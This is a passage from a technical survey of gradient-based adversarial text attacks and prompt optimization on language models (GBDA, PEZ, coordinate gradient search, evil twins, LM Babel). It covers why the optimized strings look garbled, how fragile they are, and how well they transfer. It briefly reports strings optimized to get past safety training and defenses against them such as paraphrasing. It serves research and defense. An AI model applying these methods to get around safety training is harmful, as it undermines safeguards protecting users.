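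GBDA reduces this error with the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores, divides them by a temperature T, and then applies the softmax. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight goes to the token with the highest noisy score. For example, if two tokens have noisy scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 73% and 27% at T = 1, but 99.995% and 0.005% at T = 0.1. Each draw is then close to a real text, and the noise changes which tokens get the most weight from one draw to the next.

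GBDA starts its search near the original text by giving each original token a score of 12 or 15 and every other token a score of 0. With a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, this gives each original token a probability of about 84% or 99%. GBDA then minimizes the margin of the correct label, along with penalties for text that is unusual or has drifted in meaning. After 100 updates, it samples up to 100 real texts from the final probabilities and stops at the first one the model misclassifies. This takes about 20 seconds per text.

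Guo and colleagues report that GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy on news classification from 94.2% to 2.5%, although their results table gives the original accuracy as 95.1%. BERT-Attack, a strong method that does not use gradients, reduced accuracy on the same task to 10.6%. On film reviews from IMDB, GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy from 93.0% to 3.0%.

Some of these changes did not cause real errors. In one example, the classifier had to judge how a second sentence relates to a first one about limits on pesticides in water. The second sentence originally said that the maximum concentration had "no assigned value", and GBDA changed "no" to "varying". The classifier's answer went from contradiction to entailment, and a careful reader might well agree with the new answer. In a news story about the computer market, GBDA changed "personal computers" to "personal consumers", which makes the new label,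 Business, easier to defend. BERT is therefore probably somewhat less fragile than its 2.5% accuracy suggests.

Converting tokens to text and back can also change them. GBDA might choose "jui" and "cy", which together spell "juicy", but the tokenizer would split that word into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected only about 2% of tokens, and they computed all their accuracies after tokenizing the text again. A more serious limitation is that GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them.

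### PEZ: projecting at every step

Nearest-token projection is more useful when applied throughout the search instead of once at the end. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, a method for finding prompts that help a model with a task. PEZ stores a continuous vector for each token in the prompt. At each step, it projects these vectors to their nearest tokens, runs the model on those tokens and computes the gradient there. It then uses the gradient to update the stored vectors, not the projected ones.

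In the two-dimensional example, a step of 0.1 times the gradient moves the vector from the origin to (0.1, −0.2). The nearest token is still the one at the origin, so the text doesn't change. If the search replaced the vector with its projection, it would return to the origin, and every later step would fail in the same way. PEZ keeps the unprojected vector, so the second step takes it to (0.2, −0.4). That point is 0.45 from the origin but only 0.32 from b, so the text changes to b. T-PGD, the method of Yuan and colleagues, also lets small steps add up in this way.

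Wen and colleagues compared PEZ with two methods that do overwrite the vector, FluentPrompt and a simplified AutoPrompt that skips the exact tests. These two methods can stall if their steps are too short, so the researchers used learning rates of 1 to 10 for them and 0.1 to 0.5 for PEZ. After this tuning, the differences were small. When GPT-2 Large classified film reviews, accuracy was 88.1% with PEZ, 88.3% with FluentPrompt and 87.6% with the simplified AutoPrompt. PEZ was about two points better than the others at news classification. Its main advantage may therefore be easier tuning rather than much better prompts.

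Wen and colleagues also optimized "soft prompts", vectors that need not correspond to any token. On the film reviews, a soft prompt reached 93.4%, about five points more than any prompt made of real tokens. In news classification with four training examples per category, the difference was six points (79.9% against 74.0%). These gaps roughly measure how much performance is lost by restricting the search to real tokens. The loss is much greater if the search ignores the vocabulary until the end. In earlier work that Wen and colleagues cite, replacing the vectors of a finished soft prompt with their nearest tokens severely reduced its performance.

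PEZ needs only one forward and one backward pass per step, while AutoPrompt also runs the model on every candidate in its shortlist. But PEZ never checks whether the new tokens are better than the old ones before adopting them.

### How much the gradient helps

A search without gradients can try replacements and keep those that work. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared HotFlip with such a search, which changed random characters to any others in the alphabet and tracked only the classifier's output. HotFlip succeeded much more often, but part of its lead came from beam search, since it did worse when it considered only one sequence of edits at a time.

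Lei and colleagues separated the roles of the gradient more clearly. They compared three ways of replacing up to 20% of the words in a text, all with the same candidate words and the same type of classifier. The first relied entirely on first-order estimates. The second ignored gradients and tested replacements one word at a time. The third used the size of the gradient at each word to decide which five words to change next, then tested combinations of replacements for them. The success rates were:

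| Texts | Estimates only | Exact tests only | Gradient chooses the positions, exact tests choose the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| E-mails (spam detection) | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The combined method also needed only a fifth to a third as much time as the one without gradients. In these experiments, the gradient was good for finding which words to replace but poor for choosing their replacements. The comparison somewhat overstates the gradient's value, because the combined method could change five words at once. As Lei and colleagues point out, the classifier's output contained random noise that sometimes hid the effect of a single replacement.

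Berger and colleagues question whether these tasks need a sophisticated search. They attacked a BERT model that classifies film reviews, without access to its weights. Their method estimates a gradient by trying several neighbours of a word and measuring how the model's scores change. It then moves the word's embedding in the direction that looks best and projects it to the nearest token. They compared this method with a greedy search that tests every candidate, and with simple rules such as picking a random neighbour or the farthest one allowed.

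In the constrained searches, the new word had to be the same part of speech as the old one and have a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.9, and the whole sentence had to remain similar. The unconstrained searches, covered in the last two columns of the table, could use any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours.

| Search | Success with constraints | Success without constraints | Queries per text | Words changed |
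|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, testing every candidate | 20.6% | 100% | 1,112 | 9.2% |
| Estimated gradient | 20.4% | 97.9% | 119 | 17.8% |
| Random neighbours, repeated until the label changes | 17.3% | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |
| Farthest neighbour, one pass through the text | 12.3% | 78.3% | 11 | 27.1% |
| Closest neighbour, one pass through the text | 11.1% | 55.5% | 13 | 30.0% |

With constraints, random choice did almost as well as the greedy search, because so few replacements were permitted that the method of choosing among them hardly mattered. Without constraints, nearly every method that kept testing replacements succeeded, and random choice needed only a small fraction of the queries. Berger and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks can't show which search is better, because their constraints are too strict and the models are too easy to mislead. Choosing the farthest neighbour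 also worked much better than choosing the closest, as expected if longer moves in embedding space have larger effects.

But the random search changed 37.5% of the words, about four times as many as the greedy search. A review with that many words replaced may no longer express the same opinion, so the new label may be correct. Simple rules can change a label, but not with few edits. Berger and colleagues also tested only a gradient estimated from queries, which is less precise than one computed from the model's weights, so their results are weak evidence against searches with full access, such as HotFlip and GBDA.

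Gradients gave only a modest advantage even in finding text that activates a particular feature, a task that is harder than changing one of two labels and so should give them more opportunity to help. Cardoso and colleagues compared coordinate gradient search with a beam search that uses no gradients and builds a text by repeatedly adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability. The gradient search found the more strongly activating text for 56.4% of the 486 features. It did better on features in the model's early layers, while the beam search did slightly better in the last ones.

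The two methods tended to fail on different features, so Cardoso and colleagues combined them. Their hybrid begins with a beam search, then alternates at random between swaps based on the gradient and swaps based on the model's own predictions. It beat the gradient search on 70.4% of the features and the beam search on 84.0%. Starting from text that the model had written worked better than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. Even from the same starting text, repeated gradient searches often reached very different activations, with a median difference equal to 20% of the highest value that the feature reached on ordinary text.

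## Why the strings look garbled and what models read in them

The prompts and triggers that gradient searches produce rarely read like sentences. They mix word fragments, punctuation, scraps of computer code and several languages. Most of this garbling comes from the search. The evidence is mixed on whether the strings still mean something to the model.

### Causes of the garbling

The loss measures only how the model responds to a text, so the search does not favor a clear sentence over a jumble of symbols with the same loss. Cardoso and colleagues say this is why coordinate gradient search usually returns gibberish, since nothing restricts which tokens may follow one another.

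Without such a restriction, a search will usually find nonsense because nonsense strings far outnumber readable ones. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, strings of 20 tokens. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, gives a rough estimate of how many are readable. *Talking Nonsense* reports a perplexity of roughly 60 for LLaMA2-7B on plain English prompts, which means that the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely ones. With 60 plausible choices at each position, there would be 60²⁰, or about 10³⁶, ordinary strings, which is one in 10⁵⁸. Even if an ordinary string were 10²⁴ times as likely as a random one to have the desired effect, working nonsense strings would outnumber working readable ones by 10³⁴ to 1.

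Much of a typical model's vocabulary isn't English. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) ran the Llama tokenizer on a collection of English texts and found that about 15,000 of its 32,000 tokens never occurred. If a search picked tokens at random, a 20-token string would contain nine or ten of these on average, and would have about a 3 in a million chance of containing none.

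Changing one token at a time makes the strings more garbled. To get from "a red car" to "an old car", a search has to pass through "an red car" or "a old car". A person would then fix the grammar, but the search makes the second change only if it also lowers the loss.

Some of the garbled tokens are there only because the length of the string is fixed in advance. *Evil twins are not that evil*, by Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, examined ten-token prompts that make Pythia-6.9B produce a chosen continuation. The researchers deleted tokens as long as the continuation stayed exactly the same. They could shorten 73.2% of the prompts, by 2.6 tokens on average. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar tokens made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of the rest. The fixed length therefore explains some of the strangest tokens but not most of the garbling, since only about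 a fifth of all tokens could be deleted.

Strings look less garbled when the search edits an existing text, as HotFlip does, because most of the original words stay in place. They look most garbled when the search can change every token.

### Adding a penalty for unusual text

A search can favour readable text if the loss includes a term for it. GBDA, the method of Guo and colleagues that optimizes a mixture of tokens, minimizes

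margin loss + λ₁ · S + λ₂ · D.

S is the negative log-probability that a language model assigns to the new text, so it is large when the text is unusual. D measures how far the new text's meaning has drifted from the original's. To compute it, GBDA represents tokens as vectors that depend on the context and pairs each token of the original with the most similar token of the new text. It then subtracts the weighted average similarity from 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts.

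Suppose one swap inserts a bracket, which lowers the margin loss by 0.5 but raises S by 0.4. Another inserts an ordinary word, which lowers the margin loss by 0.3 and raises S by 0.05. If λ₁ is 0, the search picks the bracket. If λ₁ is 1, the bracket lowers the total by 0.1 and the word lowers it by 0.25, so the search picks the word. The text is then more natural, but the margin loss falls by 0.2 less than it would have with the bracket.

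Guo and colleagues show the effect on a news item about the European Union's accession talks with Turkey, which a classifier had labelled World. Without the fluency term, GBDA produced phrases such as "accessrage negotiations" and "a step closer to Uber". With it, the text mentioned "accession talks with Barcelona". The classifier labelled both versions Business. The second version is grammatical but reports something different from the original, so fluency does not guarantee that the meaning is preserved. GBDA's term for preserving meaning was also active but did not prevent the change. Raising that term's weight made the edits more conservative, but GBDA then needed more samples to mislead other classifiers equally often.

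Melamed and colleagues tested more directly whether requiring fluency makes prompts less effective. They searched for prompts that would make Vicuna-7B, a chat model, respond as it does to a given instruction. Over 100 instructions, prompts found without a fluency penalty matched the original behavior more closely than those found with one 70% of the time. Banning the 15,000 tokens that had not occurred in English text made no significant difference to the match, though the prompts contained fewer special characters. The search evidently works without the strangest symbols, so their presence in a string is weak evidence that they are needed. But the prompts built from English word pieces were still mostly incoherent.

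A fluency penalty also does not guarantee that people will understand the text better. When Cardoso and colleagues added one to their search for texts that activate features, larger penalties weakened the activation. Three raters then judged, for 60 features, how clearly each text showed the pattern the feature responds to. A moderate penalty did not significantly improve their ratings.

Another approach, *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022), restricts the candidates before the search begins. A word can be replaced only by a plausible typo, a synonym from the dictionary WordNet, or a word that BERT represents similarly in that context. This leaves about 12 candidates per word on average. The method perturbs the embeddings, then moves each one to the nearest permitted candidate. In one review of a business that needed "experienced" sales staff, changing that word to "skilled" moved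 BERT's rating from the most negative to the most positive.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a BERT model that gives Yelp reviews one of five ratings. The table shows how often each version produced any wrong rating, and how often it produced the one at the opposite end of the scale:

| Permitted replacements | Any wrong rating | Opposite rating |
|---|---|---|
| Typos only | 42.4% | 9.3% |
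| WordNet synonyms only | 84.6% | 69.3% |
| Words similar in context only | 91.3% | 79.7% |
| All three | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| HotFlip, for comparison | 71.5% | 24.0% |

The restrictions did little to weaken the attack here, since the full version of SemAttack did better than HotFlip while changing 4.3% of the words instead of 14.9%. They weaken it more when there are fewer candidate replacements, especially if the attack must produce one particular wrong answer. They also put SemAttack at a disadvantage in a test without access to BERT's weights, where BERT-Attack succeeded more often. BERT-Attack considers 48 candidates per word, and Wang and colleagues found that it sometimes replaced a word with its opposite.

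People still understood the reviews that SemAttack altered. Given a choice between the true rating and the attack's target rating, they picked the true one for 93.9% of the altered reviews and 95.6% of the originals. They rated the language of the SemAttack reviews 3.52 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for HotFlip, a small difference given how widely individual ratings varied.

These results do not show that readable text would work equally well in every task. Making a model write out a specific sentence takes far more control than changing one of five ratings, which takes a few edits to already readable text.

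### The LM Babel study

Early in 2024, Valeriia Cherepanova and James Zou measured how much control garbled prompts provide. *Talking Nonsense* calls such prompts "LM Babel". Each had 20 tokens, all exclamation marks at the start, which a coordinate gradient search improved over 1,000 rounds. The harmless targets were opening sentences from 200 Wikipedia articles, 200 news headlines and the first sentences of 200 company e-mails. A prompt counted as successful if the model's answer contained the exact target when the model always chose its most probable token. The success rates were:

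| Model | Wikipedia | Headlines | E-mails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

These models date from 2023, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that Vicuna was easier to steer because its extensive training to be helpful made it more responsive to unfamiliar input.

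Some failed outputs were close to the target. One target described *Moskva* as the second and final album of the Russian pop group Glukoza, but Vicuna-7B attributed it to a post-hardcore band called Glintshake. When Cherepanova and Zou also counted answers very similar to the target, the success rate for Vicuna-7B on Wikipedia sentences rose from 66% to 80%.

Short targets were much easier than long ones. For targets of up to 10 tokens, the success rate was 91% on Vicuna-7B and 71% on LLaMA2-7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, it was below 20% on Vicuna-7B and below 10% on LLaMA2-7B. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the prompt mainly influences the first few tokens of the answer, after which the model relies increasingly on what it has already written. Exact matching also penalizes length, because one wrong token makes the attempt a failure. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens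 raised LLaMA2-7B's success rate from 40% to 67% on Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% on headlines.

When the targets were strings of random tokens, fewer than 3% of searches succeeded. The prompt therefore only has to supply what the model would not have predicted anyway, rather than spell out the target token by token. Cherepanova and Zou also used 60 sentences about the Harry Potter books as targets, on which LLaMA2-7B had an average loss of 3.19 per token, so a 15-token sentence would have a total loss of about 48. Picking one token at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 corresponds to a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.4, so specifying the sentence takes about as much information as specifying four or five random tokens. In Fort's experiments, a much smaller model needed about eight replaced input tokens for each random output token. At that ratio, a 20-token prompt would control two or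 three random tokens.

The Harry Potter sentences are further evidence that the model supplies much of the target. LLaMA2-7B reproduced 66% of them. A version that other researchers had trained to forget the books reproduced 36% and had a higher average loss on the sentences, 4.28.

Cherepanova and Zou label these losses "perplexity", but many of the values in their tables are below 1, which is impossible for a perplexity. Their formula confirms that the values are logarithms. For Wikipedia sentences on LLaMA2-7B, they report 0.60 after a garbled prompt and 1.9 after the plain request "Repeat this sentence", followed by the sentence. The actual perplexities are therefore about 1.8 and 6.7, so the garbled prompt made the target more predictable than the direct request did. On Vicuna-7B, the request did better, with a logarithm of 1.1 compared with 1.3 for the garbled prompt. The request may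 do worse on LLaMA2 because that model tends to begin its reply with a polite phrase, which makes the first words of the target less likely.

Some tokens in the strings were related to the target text. On average, the strings shared about 2 of their 20 tokens with the target, though strings that shared more were not significantly more likely to succeed. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "ipedia", which never occurred in the targets, and some prompts for headlines contained "news" or "title". A successful prompt for a sentence about Hennepin Avenue in Minneapolis included "wiki", "Road" and "Minnesota". These tokens probably work as they do in ordinary text, by indicating the kind of document and its subject.

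The garbled prompts were about as unpredictable to LLaMA2-7B as random tokens, with average losses of 11.73 and 11.56, compared with 4.10 for natural prompts. Cherepanova and Zou also measured conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about a token when the one before it is known. It was 13.08 for the garbled prompts, 13.35 for random strings and 12.06 for natural prompts, which is slight evidence that the garbled prompts have some structure. However, they used at most a few hundred short prompts per model and target set, so most pairs of tokens can only have occurred once, and a few frequently repeated tokens such as "wiki" could lower the entropy even if the prompts had no grammar.

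### Accidents or meaningful features

One interpretation is that the strings work by accident. Training determines how a model responds to ordinary text but leaves its response to other input largely to chance, so among 10⁹⁴ strings, some will happen to trigger the desired output. The other interpretation is that a string works because it contains information the model also uses in ordinary text, even if people have trouble seeing it. If so, its tokens should be related in meaning to the output, and the string should also help with tasks it was not optimized for.

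Melamed and colleagues gave the second interpretation some of its best-known examples. For each instruction p*, they collected 100 responses from Vicuna-7B and searched for another prompt p that made those responses as likely as possible. They measured the difference between the two prompts by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

d(p*, p) = average of [log P(response | p*) − log P(response | p)],

where the average is over responses to p*. It is zero only if both prompts lead to the same distribution of responses. For "Describe the star formation process", the search found a string that began "Produ bundcules" and ended "of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4 had seen the same 100 responses and guessed that the prompt was "What leads to the creation of new stars?" Its guess had a divergence of 16.3. On a logarithmic average, the garbled prompt made the original responses about 80 times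 less likely than the true instruction did, and GPT-4's question made them about 12 million times less likely.

Melamed and colleagues call such prompts "evil twins". When the search started from GPT-4's guess, the result was closer to the original than the guess was for 92% of the instructions, compared with only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. Some of the twins' success therefore comes from the readable text the search started from. The measure also favours them, because it scores a prompt on how well it reproduces the exact wording of the responses. GPT-4's question asks for much the same information, but may lead to answers that begin differently.

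Many twins contain recognizable remnants of the instruction. The one for "Name two ways to aerate soil" includes "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two" but would look like noise to a reader who knows only English. However, Melamed and colleagues found that the twins generally depended more on all their tokens than the original instructions did, so the recognizable words can't be the whole explanation.

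*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) examined the internals of two OPT models as they answered factual questions, such as which continent a place belongs to. The questions used either human-written templates or five-token templates found by AutoPrompt. The larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, answered 28.8% correctly with the human templates and 46.1% with the garbled ones, although the garbled ones had a perplexity of about 30,300, compared with 400 for the human ones. The comparison somewhat favors the garbled templates, because AutoPrompt had tuned them to this model with up to 1,000 examples per type of question.

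Garbled and human templates activated largely different units, the individual elements in the network's layers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds, including a third kind made of vectors that match no token. In the smaller model, the units typical of garbled templates responded most to items such as "iterator", "json" and "filename", while those typical of human templates responded to ordinary words. This fits the idea that the model handles garbled input in an unusual way. But the same units were active across different questions, so Kervadec and colleagues doubt that each template exploits a different chance quirk of the model. They suggest that training created a general pathway for unnatural input as a side effect.

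The evidence about that pathway is limited, because only four units in each model met the strict criteria for being typical of garbled templates, though looser criteria gave similar results. In the larger model, these units responded to more ordinary words, and the overlap with human templates tended to be higher. The difference may therefore shrink as models grow.

Kervadec and colleagues also ran AutoPrompt on OPT models with random weights, and the resulting templates had 0% accuracy in nearly all cases. The effect therefore depends on training, but this result does little to distinguish the two interpretations, because an untrained model contains no information about continents and could hardly answer correctly with any prompt.

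A template found for the larger model on the continent question mixes "Antarctica" and "Station", which have an obvious connection with geography, with "sequels" and "rough", which have none.

Rakotonirina and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the OPT study, found the same mixture in a systematic study. After removing superfluous tokens from their prompts, they looked for replacements that left the continuation unchanged. Some tokens, which they call fillers, could be replaced by hundreds of unrelated ones. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, often close in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". The strings are partly intelligible to a person who knows what they produce. When the researchers marked the tokens that looked important to them, knowing the continuation but not the replacement results, half of the marked tokens had no more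 than 2 substitutes, while the median for the others was 15.

The last token matters most, and it usually connects naturally to the continuation. Most neighbouring pairs of tokens in the garbled prompts never occur in Pythia's training data, but the pair formed by the last prompt token and the first token of the continuation is about as common as pairs in normal text. One garbled prompt that produced a sentence from a film review contains the word "critics" and ends with an opening quotation mark. The natural prompt for the same sentence names a critic and ends with the same mark. Rakotonirina and colleagues also found that some of their edits had similar effects on natural prompts. They conclude that garbled prompts work through the model's general way of handling text, which is hard to reconcile with an entirely separate pathway. Both findings could be correct, though, because the OPT study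 compared internal activity and this one compared responses to edits.

The strongest case for meaning comes from Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They shuffled the words of a sentence, inserted exclamation marks, and then used a coordinate gradient search to find a string from which two models could reconstruct the original sentence. Afterwards they gave the string to other models along with a question in plain English. One set of sentences described events at invented companies, so the models could not know the answers already. The other consisted of 100 easy arithmetic problems. Average accuracy for five models that had played no part in the search was:

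| Text given to the model | Invented facts | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
| Optimized strings | 80% | 54% |

The search had optimized the strings for reconstruction, yet they were still useful for answering questions, which is hard to explain as an accident. They also worked better than the shuffled words, even though the shuffled version contained every word of the original, so the search must have added something that helps a model work out how the words belong together.

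Duan and colleagues report that the optimized strings have an even larger advantage over a method that keeps only the 70% of tokens with the most influence on the model. Llama 3 70B solved 75% of the arithmetic problems from the optimized strings and 24% from the shortened text. But this comparison is less convincing. In the example they print, about a starfish with 14 arms, the optimized string keeps the number 14, but the shortened text loses it, so nobody could solve the problem from that version.

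To see how models extract the meaning, Duan and colleagues removed one token at a time and measured the change in Llama 3 8B's final internal vector. Removing a token that came from the original sentence tended to change the vector more than removing an added one. The model's representation of the string also moved closer to that of the original sentence after the model processed the relevant words of the question. This suggests that the string alone may be ambiguous and that the question helps to resolve the ambiguity.

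They then trained three models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, replacing the instructions with optimized strings and leaving the answers in normal English. A GPT-4o judge preferred these models' responses to those of models trained on readable instructions 49.7% of the time on average, practically a tie. However, a model can learn a good deal from the answers alone, which weakens this evidence. On separate tests, Gemma 2 9B scored 60.5% after training with either kind of instruction and 58.2% after training with none. The strings made a clearer difference for Llama 3 70B, which scored 74.8% with them and 63.1% with no instructions.

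The study's title echoes the argument of Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial images contain real but imperceptible patterns. The strings support that idea less than the title suggests, since much of what the models use in them is ordinary words in an odd order. Cardoso and colleagues' ratings suggest the same. Among texts found by a search without a fluency penalty, those that activated a feature more strongly tended to show its pattern more clearly to people (correlation 0.645), and the most strongly activating texts were mostly interpretable.

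A better test of whether models find meaning where people can't would use strings that share no words with the original. Duan and colleagues tried this by starting the search without the original words and excluding them from the candidates, and the results were much worse. They attribute this to the limits of current search methods, and a stronger search might do better. For now, the evidence that garbled strings convey meaning comes mostly from strings that still contain recognizable words.

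## How easily an optimized string stops working

Most optimized strings lose their effect after a change to one or two tokens. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou tested this on the garbled 20-token prompts that had made LLaMA2 or Vicuna write out a chosen sentence. They removed, replaced or rearranged randomly chosen tokens, repeating each edit with five random seeds, and checked whether the answer still contained the exact sentence.

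### Edits to the string

Removing or replacing a single token broke over 70% of the working prompts, and changing two or more broke over 90%. These figures are consistent with each edit independently leaving 30% of prompts working, since two edits would then leave 9%. Rearranging tokens broke slightly fewer prompts, though moving at least four tokens still broke over 95%.

Removing all the punctuation broke 97% of the garbled prompts. This doesn't show that punctuation is especially important, because these prompts often contain several punctuation marks, and removing any two tokens does nearly as much damage.

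According to the paper's introduction, fewer than 20% of the prompts still work after one token is removed, which would mean that over 80% break. The 70% figure is probably safer to use because it comes from the section that describes the experiment.

Requiring an exact match makes the prompts look more fragile than they are. If each token of a 15-token output sentence independently had a 95% chance of staying the same after an edit to the prompt, the whole sentence would stay the same only 46% of the time. Some prompts counted as broken may therefore still produce something close to the target. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, a garbled prompt made Pythia-6.9B write about "the largest city in Arizona". Replacing "Phoenix" in the prompt with "Toronto" changed "Arizona" to "Canada" in the output.

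Rakotonirina and colleagues deleted every superfluous token from their prompts, then tried 10,000 common tokens in each remaining position. On average, 303 of them (about 3%) left the continuation unchanged. In half of the positions, 15 or fewer did.

Rakotonirina and colleagues had also found that 73% of their prompts still worked without at least one of their tokens. They searched for a token that each prompt could do without, while Cherepanova and Zou removed tokens at random, so the two results need not conflict. Only about a fifth of the tokens in Rakotonirina and colleagues' prompts were superfluous, so deleting one at random would have broken roughly four prompts in five.

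### Narrow and wide minima

A coordinate gradient search ends at or near a minimum of the loss, which is a string with a lower loss than the strings most similar to it. The minimum is wide if those similar strings also have a low loss, and narrow if almost any edit raises the loss sharply. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 20-token prompt has about 640,000 neighbours that differ in one token, and at a wide minimum most of them would still produce the target. The edit tests suggest that the minima of garbled prompts are narrow.

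The search does not favour wide minima, because it selects strings for low loss without checking whether the result would survive edits. Suppose that one string has a loss of 0.3 and its neighbours average 3.0, while another has a loss of 0.4 and its neighbours average 0.5. The search keeps the first string because its loss is lower. The edit tests therefore measure only the fragility of the strings that the search found. Other strings might produce the same output and survive many edits, but the tests don't estimate how common they are.

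Fragility would also be less remarkable if natural prompts broke as easily. Cherepanova and Zou did not edit natural prompts, and their comparison with a plain request to repeat the sentence measured the depth of a minimum rather than its width. Rakotonirina and colleagues also ran their deletion test on natural prompts from Wikipedia. The table shows how many prompts could lose at least one token without changing the continuation. For natural prompts, it counts only deletions among the last ten tokens, since the optimized prompts had only ten.

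| Model | Optimized prompts | Natural prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 60% | 95% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 73% | 95% |
| Pythia-12B | 86% | 99% |
| OLMo-1B | 60% | 97% |
| OLMo-7B | 60% | 98% |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 27% | 90% |

Natural prompts were clearly more tolerant, but the comparison favors them. They averaged about 39 tokens, so removing one still left the model plenty of context. The target was also the model's own continuation of the natural prompt. Natural prompts of ten tokens would make a fairer comparison.

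Melamed and colleagues ran a similar test on "evil twins" and natural instructions. They replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown word, and the distribution of responses generally shifted more for the twins than for the natural instructions. They concluded from this that the twins depend more on all their tokens.

The evidence on word order is mixed. In the Pythia models, shuffling the tokens changed the responses to nearly every natural prompt more than the responses to its optimized twin. In Mistral, the twin was more sensitive to order in about three quarters of the pairs, and in Vicuna there was no clear difference. After deleting superfluous tokens from both kinds of prompt, Rakotonirina and colleagues found that shuffling the rest almost completely destroyed the continuation for both.

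*Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger difference for RoBERTa on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Shuffling prompts found by AutoPrompt lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 54.2%, while shuffling a handwritten prompt lowered it only from 95.1% to 92.7%. However, the researchers had trained the model's weights on the task with the handwritten prompt but not with the AutoPrompt prompts. The trained model hardly needed a prompt, since it still scored 94.6% after they deleted every prompt token. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about the effect of natural wording itself.

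### Surrounding text, re-splitting and sampling

A string can also fail when the text around it changes. Whether it does depends largely on what the search optimized it for. Wallace and colleagues averaged the loss over many film reviews, so their triggers also worked on reviews that the search had never used. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) repeated the experiment on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. A five-token trigger lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and a ten-token trigger lowered it to 0.4%. A string can therefore work in new surroundings even if editing it would make it fail.

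Prompts lose more accuracy when they are moved to a different kind of text. Ishibashi and colleagues used two collections of sentence pairs with the same three labels. On the smaller collection, prompts that AutoPrompt had learned there scored 68.3%, while prompts it had learned on the larger one scored 42.9%. On the larger collection, switching to prompts learned on the smaller one lowered accuracy only from 37.7% to 36.1%, but accuracy had little room to fall because guessing would score about 33%.

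An optimized string can also become less effective when the same characters are split into different tokens. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested this by making the tokenizer randomly skip 40% of its merges, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". For strings optimized to get past safety training, success rates fell by a third to a half on the two models used in the optimization, but did not fall on another model. The change also made one model worse at following ordinary instructions, lowering its test score from 54.4% to 47.6%.

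Rewording the whole prompt was more effective. When Jain and colleagues had another model paraphrase each prompt, success rates on the same two models fell almost to what they were without the strings. Paraphrasing also reduced performance on ordinary instructions by about 10 to 15%.

An optimized string can also fail without any edit if the model samples its answers. Cherepanova and Zou ran every test at temperature 0, at which a model always picks its most probable token. At a temperature of 1, it draws each token at random according to the probabilities. For Wikipedia sentences, the average loss per target token after a garbled prompt was 0.26 on Vicuna-7B and 0.60 on LLaMA2-7B. With these averages, the probability of drawing a complete 15-token target would be e^(−0.26 × 15), or 2%, on Vicuna and about 0.01% on LLaMA2. After the plain request to repeat the sentence, it would be 26% on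 Vicuna. The success rates in *Talking Nonsense* would therefore probably be much lower with sampling. The evil twins are less exposed to this problem because Melamed and colleagues optimized and judged them on 100 sampled responses instead of one fixed answer.

### Transfer between models

Whether a string works on another model depends on how closely the models are related and on what the string is meant to do. In the most favorable results, Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins optimized on Vicuna-7B to other models, and GPT-4 rated how well each response answered the original instruction on a scale from 1 to 3. The share of responses with the top rating was 75% for Gemini Pro, 62% for GPT-4 and 36% for Claude 3 Haiku, the lowest of the group. The share for Vicuna-7B itself was 71%, which means that many of the twins lost little or no effectiveness on other models.

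Readable words left over from GPT-4's guess at the instruction probably explain much of this success, but the researchers did not test those words on their own. The same caution applies to Duan and colleagues' strings, which also worked on models that were not used in the search.

In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Carraz Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) used AutoPrompt to find five-token prompts for retrieving facts, such as a person's place of birth, and tested them on 15 models. Prompts optimized on BERT-base scored 50.1% on that model but averaged only 26.9% across all the models. Most of the drop occurred because the other models were worse at the task. Prompts optimized separately for each model averaged 32.6%, so using the BERT-base prompts everywhere lowered the average by about six points. The BERT-base prompts still beat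 handwritten ones, which averaged 22.0%.

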